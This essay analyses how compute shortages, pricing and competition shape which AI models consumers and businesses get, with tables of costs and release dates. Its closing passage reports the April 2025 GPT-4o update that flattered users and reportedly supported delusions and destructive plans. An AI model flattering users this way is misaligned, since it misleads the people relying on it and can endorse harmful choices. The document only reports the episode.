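Google could lose more search revenue from a poor assistant than the assistant could earn. If Google lost all $45 of yearly search revenue from each person who switched to ChatGPT, it could justify spending $8.70 per user on better answers as long as this kept about one in five users from leaving. OpenAI has no older business to protect, so its spending on free users has to pay off through advertising, subscriptions or the customers those users bring in later.

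Meta can earn money from its assistant without placing ads in it. Since December 2025, it has used people's conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Someone who talks about hiking, for example, may later see ads for boots. Google has been preparing to put ads in its chatbot, according to Olson.

But a company that can afford a strong free model may not provide one. In November 2026, Meta added a low-cost model called Muse Ember. Artificial Analysis scored it at 36 on its Intelligence Index, compared with 44 for Meta's Muse Wonder and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. It also found that Muse Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Muse Wonder. A company with billions of users would probably be tempted to give up eight points to save 98% of the cost, particularly if few people noticed. The savings could go toward wider distribution, more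 images and video, or a free service with no message limit.

Anthropic, by contrast, sells no advertising. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini, MediaPost reported. Anthropic's free users cost it relatively little in total, but it can recover that cost only if some of them subscribe or bring Claude to work.

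OpenAI has the most free users to support, and its priorities are changing. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a December 3 memo to put near-term revenue ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users. Brockman also argued that more efficient computing would free up capacity for earning revenue, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI's sprint toward an IPO"). The company still plans to add users. But even after Cyber Monday, advertising supplied only about 6% of OpenAI's $50 billion run rate, so a team that has to show revenue within six months may do better by selling to businesses than by improving the free plan.

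## How do chip and power shortages affect which customers are served?

A company that is short of computing capacity does best by turning away the customers who pay least per unit of computing, even if they are profitable to serve. In 2026, this gave AI companies reason to limit subscribers who ran agents on flat-rate plans and free users who wanted long reasoning. They had little reason to limit people who pay $20 a month and mostly chat, since these subscribers pay more per token than businesses do.

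### Dividing a fixed number of chips

An AI company cannot add many chips within a few weeks, so in the short run it has to divide a fixed number of rack-hours among everyone who wants them. To earn the most, it would rank the possible uses by revenue per rack-hour and work down the list until the racks are full. The best use that doesn't fit sets a threshold, λ, equal to what that use would have paid per rack-hour:

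serve a use only if its revenue per rack-hour is at least λ.

This threshold, λ, is the opportunity cost of computing. It depends on what other customers would pay, so it can be far above the cost of running the rack. If businesses are waiting to buy tokens at full API prices, and serving those tokens costs Anthropic 15% of the price, λ is 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7, times the cost. If some racks are idle, there is room for every use, so λ is zero and any customer who pays for the extra electricity is worth serving.

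Suppose a subscriber uses 25% of a $200 Claude plan whose full allowance is worth $8,000 at API prices. That is $2,000 of tokens, which cost Anthropic $300 to serve at an 85% inference margin. Whether this subscriber is a problem depends on what Anthropic could do with the computing instead:

| Anthropic's situation | Revenue from the subscriber | What the computing would otherwise earn or save | Effect of serving the subscriber |
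|---|---|---|---|
| Racks full, API buyer waiting | $200 | $2,000 | $1,800 worse off |
| Anthropic can cut its computing bill to match | $200 | $300 | $100 worse off |
| Racks already under contract, some idle | $200 | almost nothing | nearly $200 better off |

When Anthropic's racks are full, the shortage therefore costs it eighteen times as much as the loss on serving the subscriber, but it forgoes nothing when racks are idle.

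By the same reasoning, a subscription should earn as much per token as the API, which is a much stricter test than covering its costs. The $200 Claude plan breaks even on cost when subscribers use about 17% of their allowance. The full allowance would cost $8,000 at API prices, so to match the API's revenue per token, they could use no more than 2.5% of it. For the $200 ChatGPT plan, the limit is 1.4% at June's allowance. OpenAI stopped selling that plan when it ran short of capacity in September, but kept the API open.

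### Light subscribers outrank businesses

The table below ranks several kinds of customer by what they pay for each dollar of computing. It uses the earlier cost estimates, with serving costs at 25% of the API price for OpenAI and 15% for Anthropic.

| Customer | Revenue per dollar of computing cost |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT free user, Sol with reasoning, December advertising rate | $0.15 |
| Claude $200 subscriber at 25% utilisation | $0.67 |
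| ChatGPT free user, short answers from Sol, December advertising rate | $1.00 |
| OpenAI API customer | $4.00 |
| Anthropic API customer | $6.67 |
| ChatGPT Plus subscriber who sends ten times the average number of messages | $8.89 |

The Plus subscriber at the bottom pays $240 a year and costs $27 to serve. OpenAI would lose money by turning that person away to make room for a business. But that subscriber would rank below the API customer after using more than about 3% of the Codex allowance, so the ranking can change as soon as someone starts using agents.

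Free users are a low priority when computing capacity is short, but giving them short answers uses little of it. Serving 1.1 billion people with short answers from Sol would cost about $3 billion a year. At $12.5 million per megawatt per year, the middle of Dylan Patel's range for the cost of computing, that would take 240 megawatts. OpenAI told investors that it expected to have gigawatts "in the mid-single digit range" by the end of 2026, according to *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, an investor's newsletter from the spring. If that means five gigawatts, short answers for free users would use about 5% of it. Reasoning before every answer would raise that to about 1.6 gigawatts, or a third. A shortage is therefore a good reason to withhold long reasoning from free users, but not to stop serving them.

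### Is a business really waiting?

The $1,800 loss assumes that a business would buy all of the subscriber's tokens at list price, which is doubtful. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and the company would have had little reason to offer them if buyers were waiting to pay full price. If the business would pay only half the list price, Anthropic would forgo $800.

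The threshold also changes by the hour. It may be close to the API price at busy times in the American working day and near zero at night. A subscriber whom Anthropic turns away during a shortage may not come back when it has more chips, or may recommend a competitor at work. Companies therefore have reason to keep some customers who fall below the threshold, particularly if they expect the shortage to be brief.

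### What a megawatt earns

Companies usually measure data-centre capacity in megawatts of power. 许 reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that Anthropic's inference revenue rose from about $16 million per megawatt in 2025 to more than $60 million in October 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the improvement in Anthropic's economics to newer hardware, better software and more capable models.

许 does not give the formula, but other figures from the same discussion lead to a similar result. The analysts put Anthropic's run rate at $80 billion and its capacity at under five gigawatts. Serving paying customers took $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of the year, or 27%. If it also takes 27% of the power, that is at most 1,350 megawatts, and

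$80 billion / 1,350 megawatts ≈ $59 million per megawatt.

The $60 million is what a megawatt earns while it serves customers. Averaged over all five of Anthropic's gigawatts, including those used for training, the figure is only $16 million per megawatt.

A consumer service competing for power would have needed to earn almost four times as much per megawatt in 2026 as in 2025 to match Anthropic's average. At $20 million per megawatt, it would have beaten that average in 2025 but earned only a third of it in 2026.

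Anthropic has paid rents close to the $60 million. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for a site near Memphis with about 300 megawatts and an estimated 220,000 chips. That works out at $50 million per megawatt a year, or $7.80 per chip-hour, compared with Pope's rough rental price of $2. In *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (roughly, "SemiAnalysis's latest conversation"), 许 also puts the rent at three to four times the market rate and adds that the owner can take the capacity back after 90 days.

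At that rent, Anthropic would keep about $10 million of the $60 million in revenue per megawatt, a 17% inference margin. Serving the subscriber who uses $2,000 of tokens would cost about $1,670 on the rented capacity instead of $300. The shortage then appears in Anthropic's accounts as an ordinary cost. It probably explains much of the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term computing in the third quarter, since SpaceX's rent alone comes to $3.75 billion a quarter.

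### Electricity is cheap, but power is scarce

A data centre drawing one megawatt all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs $0.7 million at $80 per megawatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays. Parekh puts the investment in an AI data centre at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, including chips, buildings, power equipment and networking. Spread over five years, $50 billion per gigawatt is $10 million per megawatt per year, about fourteen times the electricity bill.

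Electricity is also a small share of the cost of a single answer. In 2025, Altman said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, and Google reported 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini text prompt. At $80 per megawatt-hour, 0.34 watt-hours costs less than 0.003 cents, a little over 1% of the estimated 0.2 cents for a short answer from Sol. Agents and long reasoning use much more electricity per request, but they also use more chip time, so electricity should remain a small share of the cost.

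If the price of electricity tripled, running a site would cost $1.4 million more per megawatt each year. If a site full of chips had to wait a year for a grid connection, the company would lose up to $60 million in revenue per megawatt. Power therefore matters much more as a limit on how many chips a company can run than as an expense.

This helps explain why data-centre developers are willing to build their own power plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants dedicated to data centres, enough to power 65% of American homes. Another 200 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants are on the way for the grid, largely because of data centres. Even if a private plant's electricity cost twice as much as the grid's, the plant would pay for itself many times over by letting a site open a year early.

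Forecasts of demand have also changed quickly. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts and more than twice as much as in 2024. Dylan Patel now expects OpenAI and Anthropic alone to have more than 100 gigawatts of capacity by then, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场* (roughly, "SemiAnalysis founder: inference may overtake oil as the world's largest market"). Capacity and average use are different measures, but Patel clearly expects much more demand than the agency did.

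### What else holds back supply

A data centre with funding and electricity can still be delayed or cancelled. Parekh reports that developers or authorities delayed, withdrew or blocked at least 47 large American projects in 2026, and that the research firm Bernstein considers only about 35% of the pipeline credible. Some of Anthropic's suppliers, former bitcoin miners, have renegotiated leases and pushed back delivery dates.

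Chips also arrive late. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from others was behind schedule, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Agents make any shortage of chips and memory worse because their inputs are long.

Financing is another bottleneck. In 许's account of the prospectus discussion, SemiAnalysis's data-centre analyst said that developers could not borrow against Anthropic's credit alone. The analyst expected a stock-market listing to make this much easier.

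Anthropic also depends on suppliers that compete with it. Parekh reports that the company sought more capacity than its cloud partners were willing to provide. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to the prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). This could help consumers, since Google might run its Gemini app on chips that would otherwise have served Anthropic's business customers.

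Analysts at SemiAnalysis said in July that Google had leased out its own AI chips, known as TPUs, on long contracts with no right to take them back, and was short of them for its own models. If so, Google's decision to rent chips to other companies left fewer to serve Gemini's users, both consumers and businesses.

### Who went short

Anthropic had the more visible shortage in the spring of 2026. Subscribers hit their limits sooner, and some Claude Code users used up a five-hour allowance in under 90 minutes. The service had five major outages in March, according to *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*. Outages affect all users, so businesses were not fully protected from the shortage either.

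OpenAI was offering its subscribers more use at the time. It had told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 to Anthropic's 1.4, which it regarded as an advantage. Both companies sold similar $200 plans to similar people, so the cost of serving consumers does not easily explain the difference. OpenAI's spare capacity explains it better, although OpenAI was also trying to win programmers from Claude Code. When GPT-6 Astra used up that spare capacity in September, OpenAI restricted subscriptions as well.

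Computing also moved between companies when SpaceX rented the Memphis site to Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses. The site belonged to xAI, which makes the consumer chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX. SpaceX could have used that computing for Grok instead, though Grok's users may not have noticed any change, since SpaceX has other sites.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel argue that Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid everyone else for computing power because they earn more from each unit of it. If this is right, consumers could lose out even if neither company restricts its own plans, because companies with weaker models and less revenue per megawatt would struggle to afford the chips for a good free service.

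### Research wants the same chips

Training and research already use more of Anthropic's computing than customers do, so the best alternative use of a rack may be running experiments rather than serving business customers. Experiments bring in no revenue at the time, so the company has to guess how much a better model will earn later. Since models less than six months old supply most of Anthropic's revenue, that guess could easily be higher than what the rack would earn at today's API prices.

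In that case, businesses also pay less than the threshold, and a shortage leaves less computing for them as well as for consumers. Dwarkesh and Dylan Patel expect computing to shift from inference toward training as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

Companies have also taken chips from research to serve consumers. In March 2025, people rushed to ChatGPT to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and OpenAI gained a million users in one hour. Altman said the company had to do "a lot of unnatural things", including borrowing computing capacity from research and slowing the release of new features. Most of those users paid nothing. OpenAI evidently valued them for more than immediate revenue, or thought a public failure to serve them would be worse than delaying some research.

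### How much computing has Anthropic ordered?

The shortage may not last, because AI companies have ordered enormous amounts of computing. Published totals for Anthropic range from about $450 billion to $900 billion, mainly because they include different contracts and were counted at different times. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* drew on a confidential version of the prospectus. The most recent total comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

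| Account | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| KSL, on a confidential prospectus | at least $518 billion | Deals with six partners over a decade |
| Parekh, October | about $450 billion | Cloud agreements only |
| Parekh, October | up to $750 billion | Cloud agreements, more than $160 billion of leased Google chips, and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| Forlini, October 26 | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, and $125–150 billion starting between 2028 and 2031 |
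| Mowshowitz, October 28 | roughly $800 billion | An overall reading of the prospectus |
| First amendment, November 2 | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
| EconoTimes, on the November 10 amendment | $900.9 billion | The same categories, updated |

The best figure for what Anthropic has signed is $900.9 billion, but it may be incomplete. Sean notes that the prospectus's table of obligations omits $125 billion to $150 billion of additional Google computing. If the $900.9 billion also omits that computing, the total is more than $1 trillion. OpenAI's commitments were about $750 billion in September, when Parekh put Anthropic's at $517 billion.

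Anthropic may not receive or pay for all the computing in these totals. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions, such as whether a supplier can raise the money to build, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity, though it can cancel any part that Microsoft fails to deliver.

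The payments also run until 2045. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. About half of the total is due before the end of 2030.

### What a glut would do

Parekh gives Anthropic's expected capacity as 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. At the same efficiency, usage would have to grow by 90% in a year, or about 17% a quarter, to fill the 2027 capacity. That looks easy, since Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. But if better algorithms also let each megawatt produce three times as many tokens, usage would have to grow 5.7-fold, or about 55% a quarter. Whether Anthropic ends up with more capacity than it needs depends heavily on whether new models use up those efficiency gains, as they often have.

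Dylan Patel thinks the shortage will continue indefinitely. According to 龙, he argues that each new model can do so many more useful tasks that demand grows faster than the supply of chips. He holds this view even though his firm's tests find that intelligence per watt improves about fortyfold a year.

Business demand may have limits. Parekh notes that Microsoft and Meta have already cut their spending on Claude. According to Kahn, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases from Anthropic as of June, less than the company's revenue for a single quarter.

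If business demand fell short, the threshold would drop, and the $200 subscriber from the earlier example would bring Anthropic nearly $200 instead of costing it $1,800 in lost sales. Long reasoning for free users could become affordable for the same reason. But consumers would still compete with other uses of the idle chips. Anthropic could cut API prices to attract more business use, give the chips to its researchers or rent them to a competitor. SpaceX has already rented chips to a competitor, and SemiAnalysis says Meta plans a similar rental business to recover its investment. As long as any large AI company is short of chips, spare capacity has a market price, and consumers are worth serving only if they pay at least that much. A surplus at one company would therefore help consumers much less than a surplus across the industry.

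Companies also try to avoid a surplus. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company must order computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. If Anthropic orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. EconoTimes reports that Amodei therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of the company's forecasts. If those forecasts are sound, demand will exceed the plan about nine times out of ten. Periods of shortage, with tighter limits for the heaviest subscribers, would then be a normal result of careful planning, and a glut would occur only if both Anthropic and its competitors had badly misjudged demand.

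## Have the best models been kept from consumers, and was cost the reason?

Companies have mostly not kept their best models from consumers. Since the start of 2025, individuals willing to pay have usually been able to use a leading model on the same day as businesses, or within weeks. Anthropic has made the two clearest exceptions. It offers its Mythos models only to selected organisations because of the models' ability to assist cyberattacks. It also leaves its Fable models out of its $20 plan, probably because computing capacity is scarce and because this gives people who want Fable a reason to buy a more expensive plan.

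### Who got each model, and when

| Model | Released | Individuals | Businesses | Reason given for limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | $200 plan at once, $20 plan about a week later, never free | API at once | Shortage of chips |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | $20 and $200 plans at once | API at once, Enterprise plan a week later | None |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | All plans at once, with tight limits on free use | API at once, Enterprise plan a week later | None |
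| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | All users at once, with limits on free use | At once | None |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | Paid plans at once, not free | At once | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | No access | Selected partners | Cybersecurity |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | Paid plans at once; no access June 12 to July 1; extra charge on the $20 plan since July 20 | API at once, with the same interruption | Government order, then capacity |
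| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | No access | Selected partners, with the same interruption | Cybersecurity |
| GPT-5.6 | Mid-2026 | After a limited first release | Limited group first | Government request |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | In the $20 plan; no new $200 subscriptions September 10 to 30 | API open throughout | Capacity |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | By October 2026 | Unclear | API | Unclear |
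| Muse Wonder | October 12, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | In the Max and Ultra plans, extra charge on the $20 plan, not free | API at once, Enterprise plan when an administrator allows it | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Unclear | API | Unclear |

The unclear entries count neither for nor against a retreat from consumers.

In 2025, people with personal plans often got a model before employees of large companies did. OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5 to its personal plans a week before its Enterprise plan. Max subscribers could likewise use Fable 5.2 on the first day. In an Enterprise plan, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, the model stays off until an administrator turns it on or Anthropic adds it seven days after launch.

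GPT-4.5 is the most useful case from 2025 because it was very expensive to run. Its API price was $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, far more than any current model in the earlier price comparison. Altman said OpenAI had run out of chips, and people on the $20 plan waited about a week for access. That July, OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API but kept it in ChatGPT for its highest-paying subscribers, so businesses lost a costly model that some consumers kept. Few developers would have paid the API prices once OpenAI had a cheaper model of similar quality, but subscribers paid a flat rate and could use GPT-4.5 without thinking about the price of each answer.

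### Restrictions for security reasons

Mythos 5 is the strongest case of a model that is sold to some businesses but not to individuals. It runs on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Anthropic offered it first through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations, including Apple, use Anthropic's models to find and fix security flaws. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) lists both models at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

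Cost is a poor explanation. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, so an answer from either should take about the same amount of computing, and Anthropic charges the same price for both. The company also refuses Mythos 5 to nearly all businesses, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to reserve the model for customers who pay well.

The case is less clear for Mythos Preview, which cost more than twice as much as its successors. Anthropic gave security as its reason for limiting that model too, but having only a few dozen customers for it would also have helped a company short of chips.

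Three days after the June launch, the US government cited national security and restricted exports of the new models so that people in other countries could not use them (Mehta, 2026, *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*). Anthropic withdrew both models from businesses as well as consumers. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier, an automatic filter that checks for dangerous requests. Montti (2026) warned in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that the filter might block harmless requests.

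OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to, according to an October 2026 analysis by the legal publication Lawfare. The restriction was short, since the model was competing for Claude's subscribers by mid-July.

Security rules could still come to favour organisations over individuals. Anthropic can check who a bank is, have it sign a contract and hold it responsible for misuse, but doing this for millions of people on $20 plans would be much harder. If future models are more dangerous, individuals may have to wait longer for them even if inference costs almost nothing. Anthropic plans to widen access to Mythos 5 through a "trusted access program", and admission to it will matter more to a freelance security researcher than the price of a token.

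### Fable 5 and the $20 subscriber

Even before the government stepped in, Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after June 22 and charge for it by the token through usage credits. At launch, it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict", 9to5Mac reported.

The withdrawal disrupted this schedule. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers use it for up to half of their weekly limit and set July 8 as the new date for the switch to credits. Mehta points out that the company, not the government, chose this second restriction. Anthropic then postponed the switch several times as more people tried the model.

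On July 20 Anthropic settled on a permanent arrangement (Sood, 2026, *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all*). Subscribers to the Max plans, which start at $100 a month, can use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5. People on the $20 Pro plan have to buy credits to use it, though Anthropic gave eligible subscribers a one-time credit of $100. The same rules apply to Fable 5.1 and 5.2, except that Anthropic temporarily offered some extra use after launching 5.2.

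The $100 credit was enough for a lot of chatting but little agent work. At Fable 5's launch price, a message with 2,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens costs four cents, so the credit would pay for 2,500 messages. It would pay for fewer than four agent tasks at $26.54 each, the average cost that Artificial Analysis later measured for Fable 5.2.

This arrangement divides customers by what they pay, and it excludes many business users. Standard seats on Anthropic's Team plan and its older Enterprise plans also don't include Fable, so an office worker with a standard seat has less access than a hobbyist who pays for Max.

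### Why the line falls where it does

Fable 5's higher price per token suggests that it takes more computing power to run than Claude Opus 4.8. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* cited capacity constraints as the reason for the planned move to credits. Cost and capacity both gave Anthropic reason to limit Fable, but neither explains why it excluded the $20 plan in particular.

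Fable uses up a subscriber's weekly limit faster than other Claude models do. If it does so in proportion to its price, a given share of the limit costs Anthropic about the same whichever model the subscriber chooses. On SemiAnalysis's June figures, the full Pro allowance was worth about $400 a month at API prices. If serving tokens costs Anthropic 15% of the API price, a subscriber who used half the allowance, or $200 of tokens, would cost it about $30 on either Fable or Opus. Including Fable would raise costs only if it led people to use more of their allowance, which a better model might well do.

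If Anthropic had mainly wanted to avoid losses, it should have withheld Fable from the $200 plan first, because that plan becomes unprofitable at about half the utilisation that Pro does. Instead, it gave Fable to those subscribers, on whom it can lose the most.

A desire to sell more expensive plans explains this choice better. Suppose a Pro subscriber who wants to use Fable has $100 a month to spend. After the $20 fee, they can buy $80 of Fable use at API prices. On the $100 Max plan, half of the allowance would be worth about $1,000 on the June figures, more than twelve times as much. Anthropic has since cut its prices, so those figures are out of date, but the difference is so large that most regular Fable users would be better off upgrading.

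Anthropic probably needed a limit because it was short of computing capacity. Pro subscribers probably far outnumber Max subscribers, so excluding them frees capacity while keeping the customers who pay most. It is less clear why the exclusion has lasted. Anthropic has since added computing capacity and cut Fable's price by a fifth, but it was still short of capacity when it filed its prospectus in October. If Fable doesn't return to the $20 plan once the shortage eases, the main motive will look like getting subscribers to upgrade.

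Competition kept Anthropic from going further. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps Moonshot's Kimi 3, made the original plan untenable, because few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model. He wonders whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to free up computing power. If so, competition for subscribers can move chips from research to consumers even during a shortage.

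OpenAI's September pause on new $200 subscriptions was also due to limited capacity, and people who already had GPT-6 Astra kept their access. Neither company has, for commercial reasons, restricted a model to businesses for longer than a staggered launch would explain.

### OpenAI's new measure of success

OpenAI may be about to change its priorities. In the memo of December 3, Brockman told staff that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the company's main measure. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*, explains the term as the current value of expected future revenue. The usual formula is

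V = R₁ / (1 + d) + R₂ / (1 + d)² + R₃ / (1 + d)³ + ...,

where R₁ is the revenue expected in one year, R₂ in two years and so on, and d is the yearly discount rate. The higher the rate, the less distant revenue counts.

Suppose one project would bring in $100 million six months from now and another would bring in $150 million two years from now. At a discount rate of 30%, they are worth nearly the same today, about $88 million and $89 million. At 50%, the quicker project is worth more, about $82 million compared with $67 million. The published accounts of the memo do not give OpenAI's discount rate, but Brockman's advice to plan around six months suggests it is high.

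Free users still have some value under this measure. About one ChatGPT user in twelve now pays. If a new free user had the same chance of starting a $240-a-year subscription in two years, the first year of that subscription would be worth about $12 today at a 30% discount rate and $9 at 50%. Two years of short answers from GPT-6.2 Sol would cost OpenAI about $5.40. A new user's chance of subscribing is probably lower than one in twelve, since the keenest users have already subscribed. Still, on these numbers it would make sense for OpenAI to keep a free plan that is cheap to run, and much less sense to give every free user long answers from Astra.

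Brockman's remarks, as reported by Bloomberg and relayed by other outlets, do not settle how OpenAI will treat free users. The passages that Yildirim, Constantin and 凤凰网 quote include no instruction to serve paying customers first and no promise to keep the free plan. The closest statement, in Yildirim's account, is Brockman's point that greater efficiency lets OpenAI use more of its computing to earn money. Personal subscriptions also earn money, so this puts free users at a disadvantage but does not favour businesses over paying consumers.

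Brockman made exceptions for some slower work. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI will keep investing in drug development, and its most sustained investment will be in keeping its general reasoning models at the frontier, which Brockman expects to be the most important source of revenue over the next two years. Those models serve both consumers and enterprises.

### The case for business inside OpenAI

OpenAI's finances explain the urgency. Its run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its internal target and almost unchanged in two months. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, Yildirim reports, and it has struggled to close a funding round even after lowering the target from $30 billion to $20 billion. It also plans to list its shares in 2027, when investors will compare it with Anthropic, which listed in November.

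Selling to businesses looks like the fastest way to close the gap, but that depends on enterprise revenue growing again as it did in the third quarter, when OpenAI told Bloomberg its enterprise run rate had doubled. Its total run rate then stalled even though advertising was growing, so combined revenue from businesses and subscribers can't have grown much in October and November.

In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Thompson (2026) and Brockman discuss whether having a billion users is a disadvantage. A company with a huge free service has to divide its engineers as well as its chips, and a feature that pleases a billion casual users may be of no use to a bank.

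OpenAI took the opposite view a year earlier and put consumers first. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that the company's "code red" to improve ChatGPT delayed work on autonomous agents and advertising. Agents turned out to be what businesses wanted most. By April, OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and enterprise sales, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It's unclear how much the delay contributed to the missed targets, but it gives executives a reason not to put consumers first again.

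### Why consumers are still worth a good model

The same April report shows the risk of neglecting consumers. ChatGPT had missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was struggling to keep subscribers. Consumers have less money to spend than businesses, but they can leave a weak model sooner. A personal subscriber can switch to Claude or Gemini in a few minutes, while a large company may have to change its software and renegotiate a contract.

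Habits are another reason. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* describes people who first used ChatGPT to make sense of health symptoms or prepare for a doctor's visit, and then "brought that leverage to work" by refining drafts, checking spreadsheets and rewriting emails to customers. OpenAI has an interest in this account because it makes a costly free service look like a sales channel, but Ramp's data on company spending through personal plans give the account some independent support.

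Consumers also supply training data. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal plans unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on what business customers enter. A company that served only businesses would lose a large and varied record of what people ask for and how they react to the answers.

Not all of these reasons require a frontier model. A good free assistant is enough to build a habit or a brand, and people also produce useful training data with a mid-priced model. Competition for subscribers at $100 and above most clearly requires the best model, because those subscribers compare models closely and pay for the difference. This fits Anthropic's decision on Fable, where it relented on the expensive plans but not on the cheap one.

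### What open-weight models change

An AI company could not keep its best model from consumers for long if someone else published a similar open-weight model, because other sellers could then offer that model cheaply.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. In early December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and the best open models were still some months behind. A consumer shut out of a closed model would therefore probably wait months for an open one of similar ability. The wait could be longer for agent work, where small differences in reliability add up over many steps.

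Running such a model at home is expensive. Kimi K2.6 needs 500 gigabytes of memory for its parameters, plus room for the KV cache. Apple's Mac Studio desktop cost about $9,500 with 512 gigabytes of memory when it went on sale in 2025. The parameters would nearly fill one, so a household would need two, for about $19,000. The same money would buy nearly eight years of a $200-a-month subscription, or 2.4 million short exchanges with GPT-6.2 Sol at API prices.

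A home machine would run a Kimi K2 model fast enough for one person to chat with. The K2 models use about 32 billion of their trillion parameters for each token, or 16 gigabytes at four bits each. A machine that reads 800 gigabytes a second could therefore produce at most 50 tokens a second, many times faster than most people read. But a household would miss the saving that makes the same model so cheap in a data centre, where many users share each read of the parameters.

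Smaller models are more realistic for consumers to run themselves. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that developers may tune small models to do well on benchmarks, so the true lag could be longer.

Most consumers would therefore get open-weight models through an app or a website that rents the chips. This still depends on companies such as Moonshot continuing to publish their best models, and on enough computing being available to serve them during a shortage. Neither the developer nor a government can switch off a model that runs on a home computer, as they could a hosted one. Such a model, even if it was six months behind, might have helped the people who lost Fable 5 for nineteen days in June.

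## Who notices when a model fails?

Consumers are the most likely to make a failure public, because there are so many of them and almost nothing stops them from posting what a chatbot told them. Businesses are better at catching wrong results but often have reasons to keep quiet. When a model fails inside the company that built it, the public finds out only if the failure affects someone outside the company, an employee talks, or the company discloses it.

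Someone has to see a failure, recognise it as one, and be both free and willing to describe it. For any group of users, then,

public reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures recognised × share of those published.

If frontier models moved from consumers to businesses, people would probably recognise a larger share of the models' failures, but they would probably use the models fewer times and publish a smaller share of the failures.

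### The update that flattered everyone

In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, began to flatter its users. OpenAI started rolling out an update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. People soon complained that the model praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

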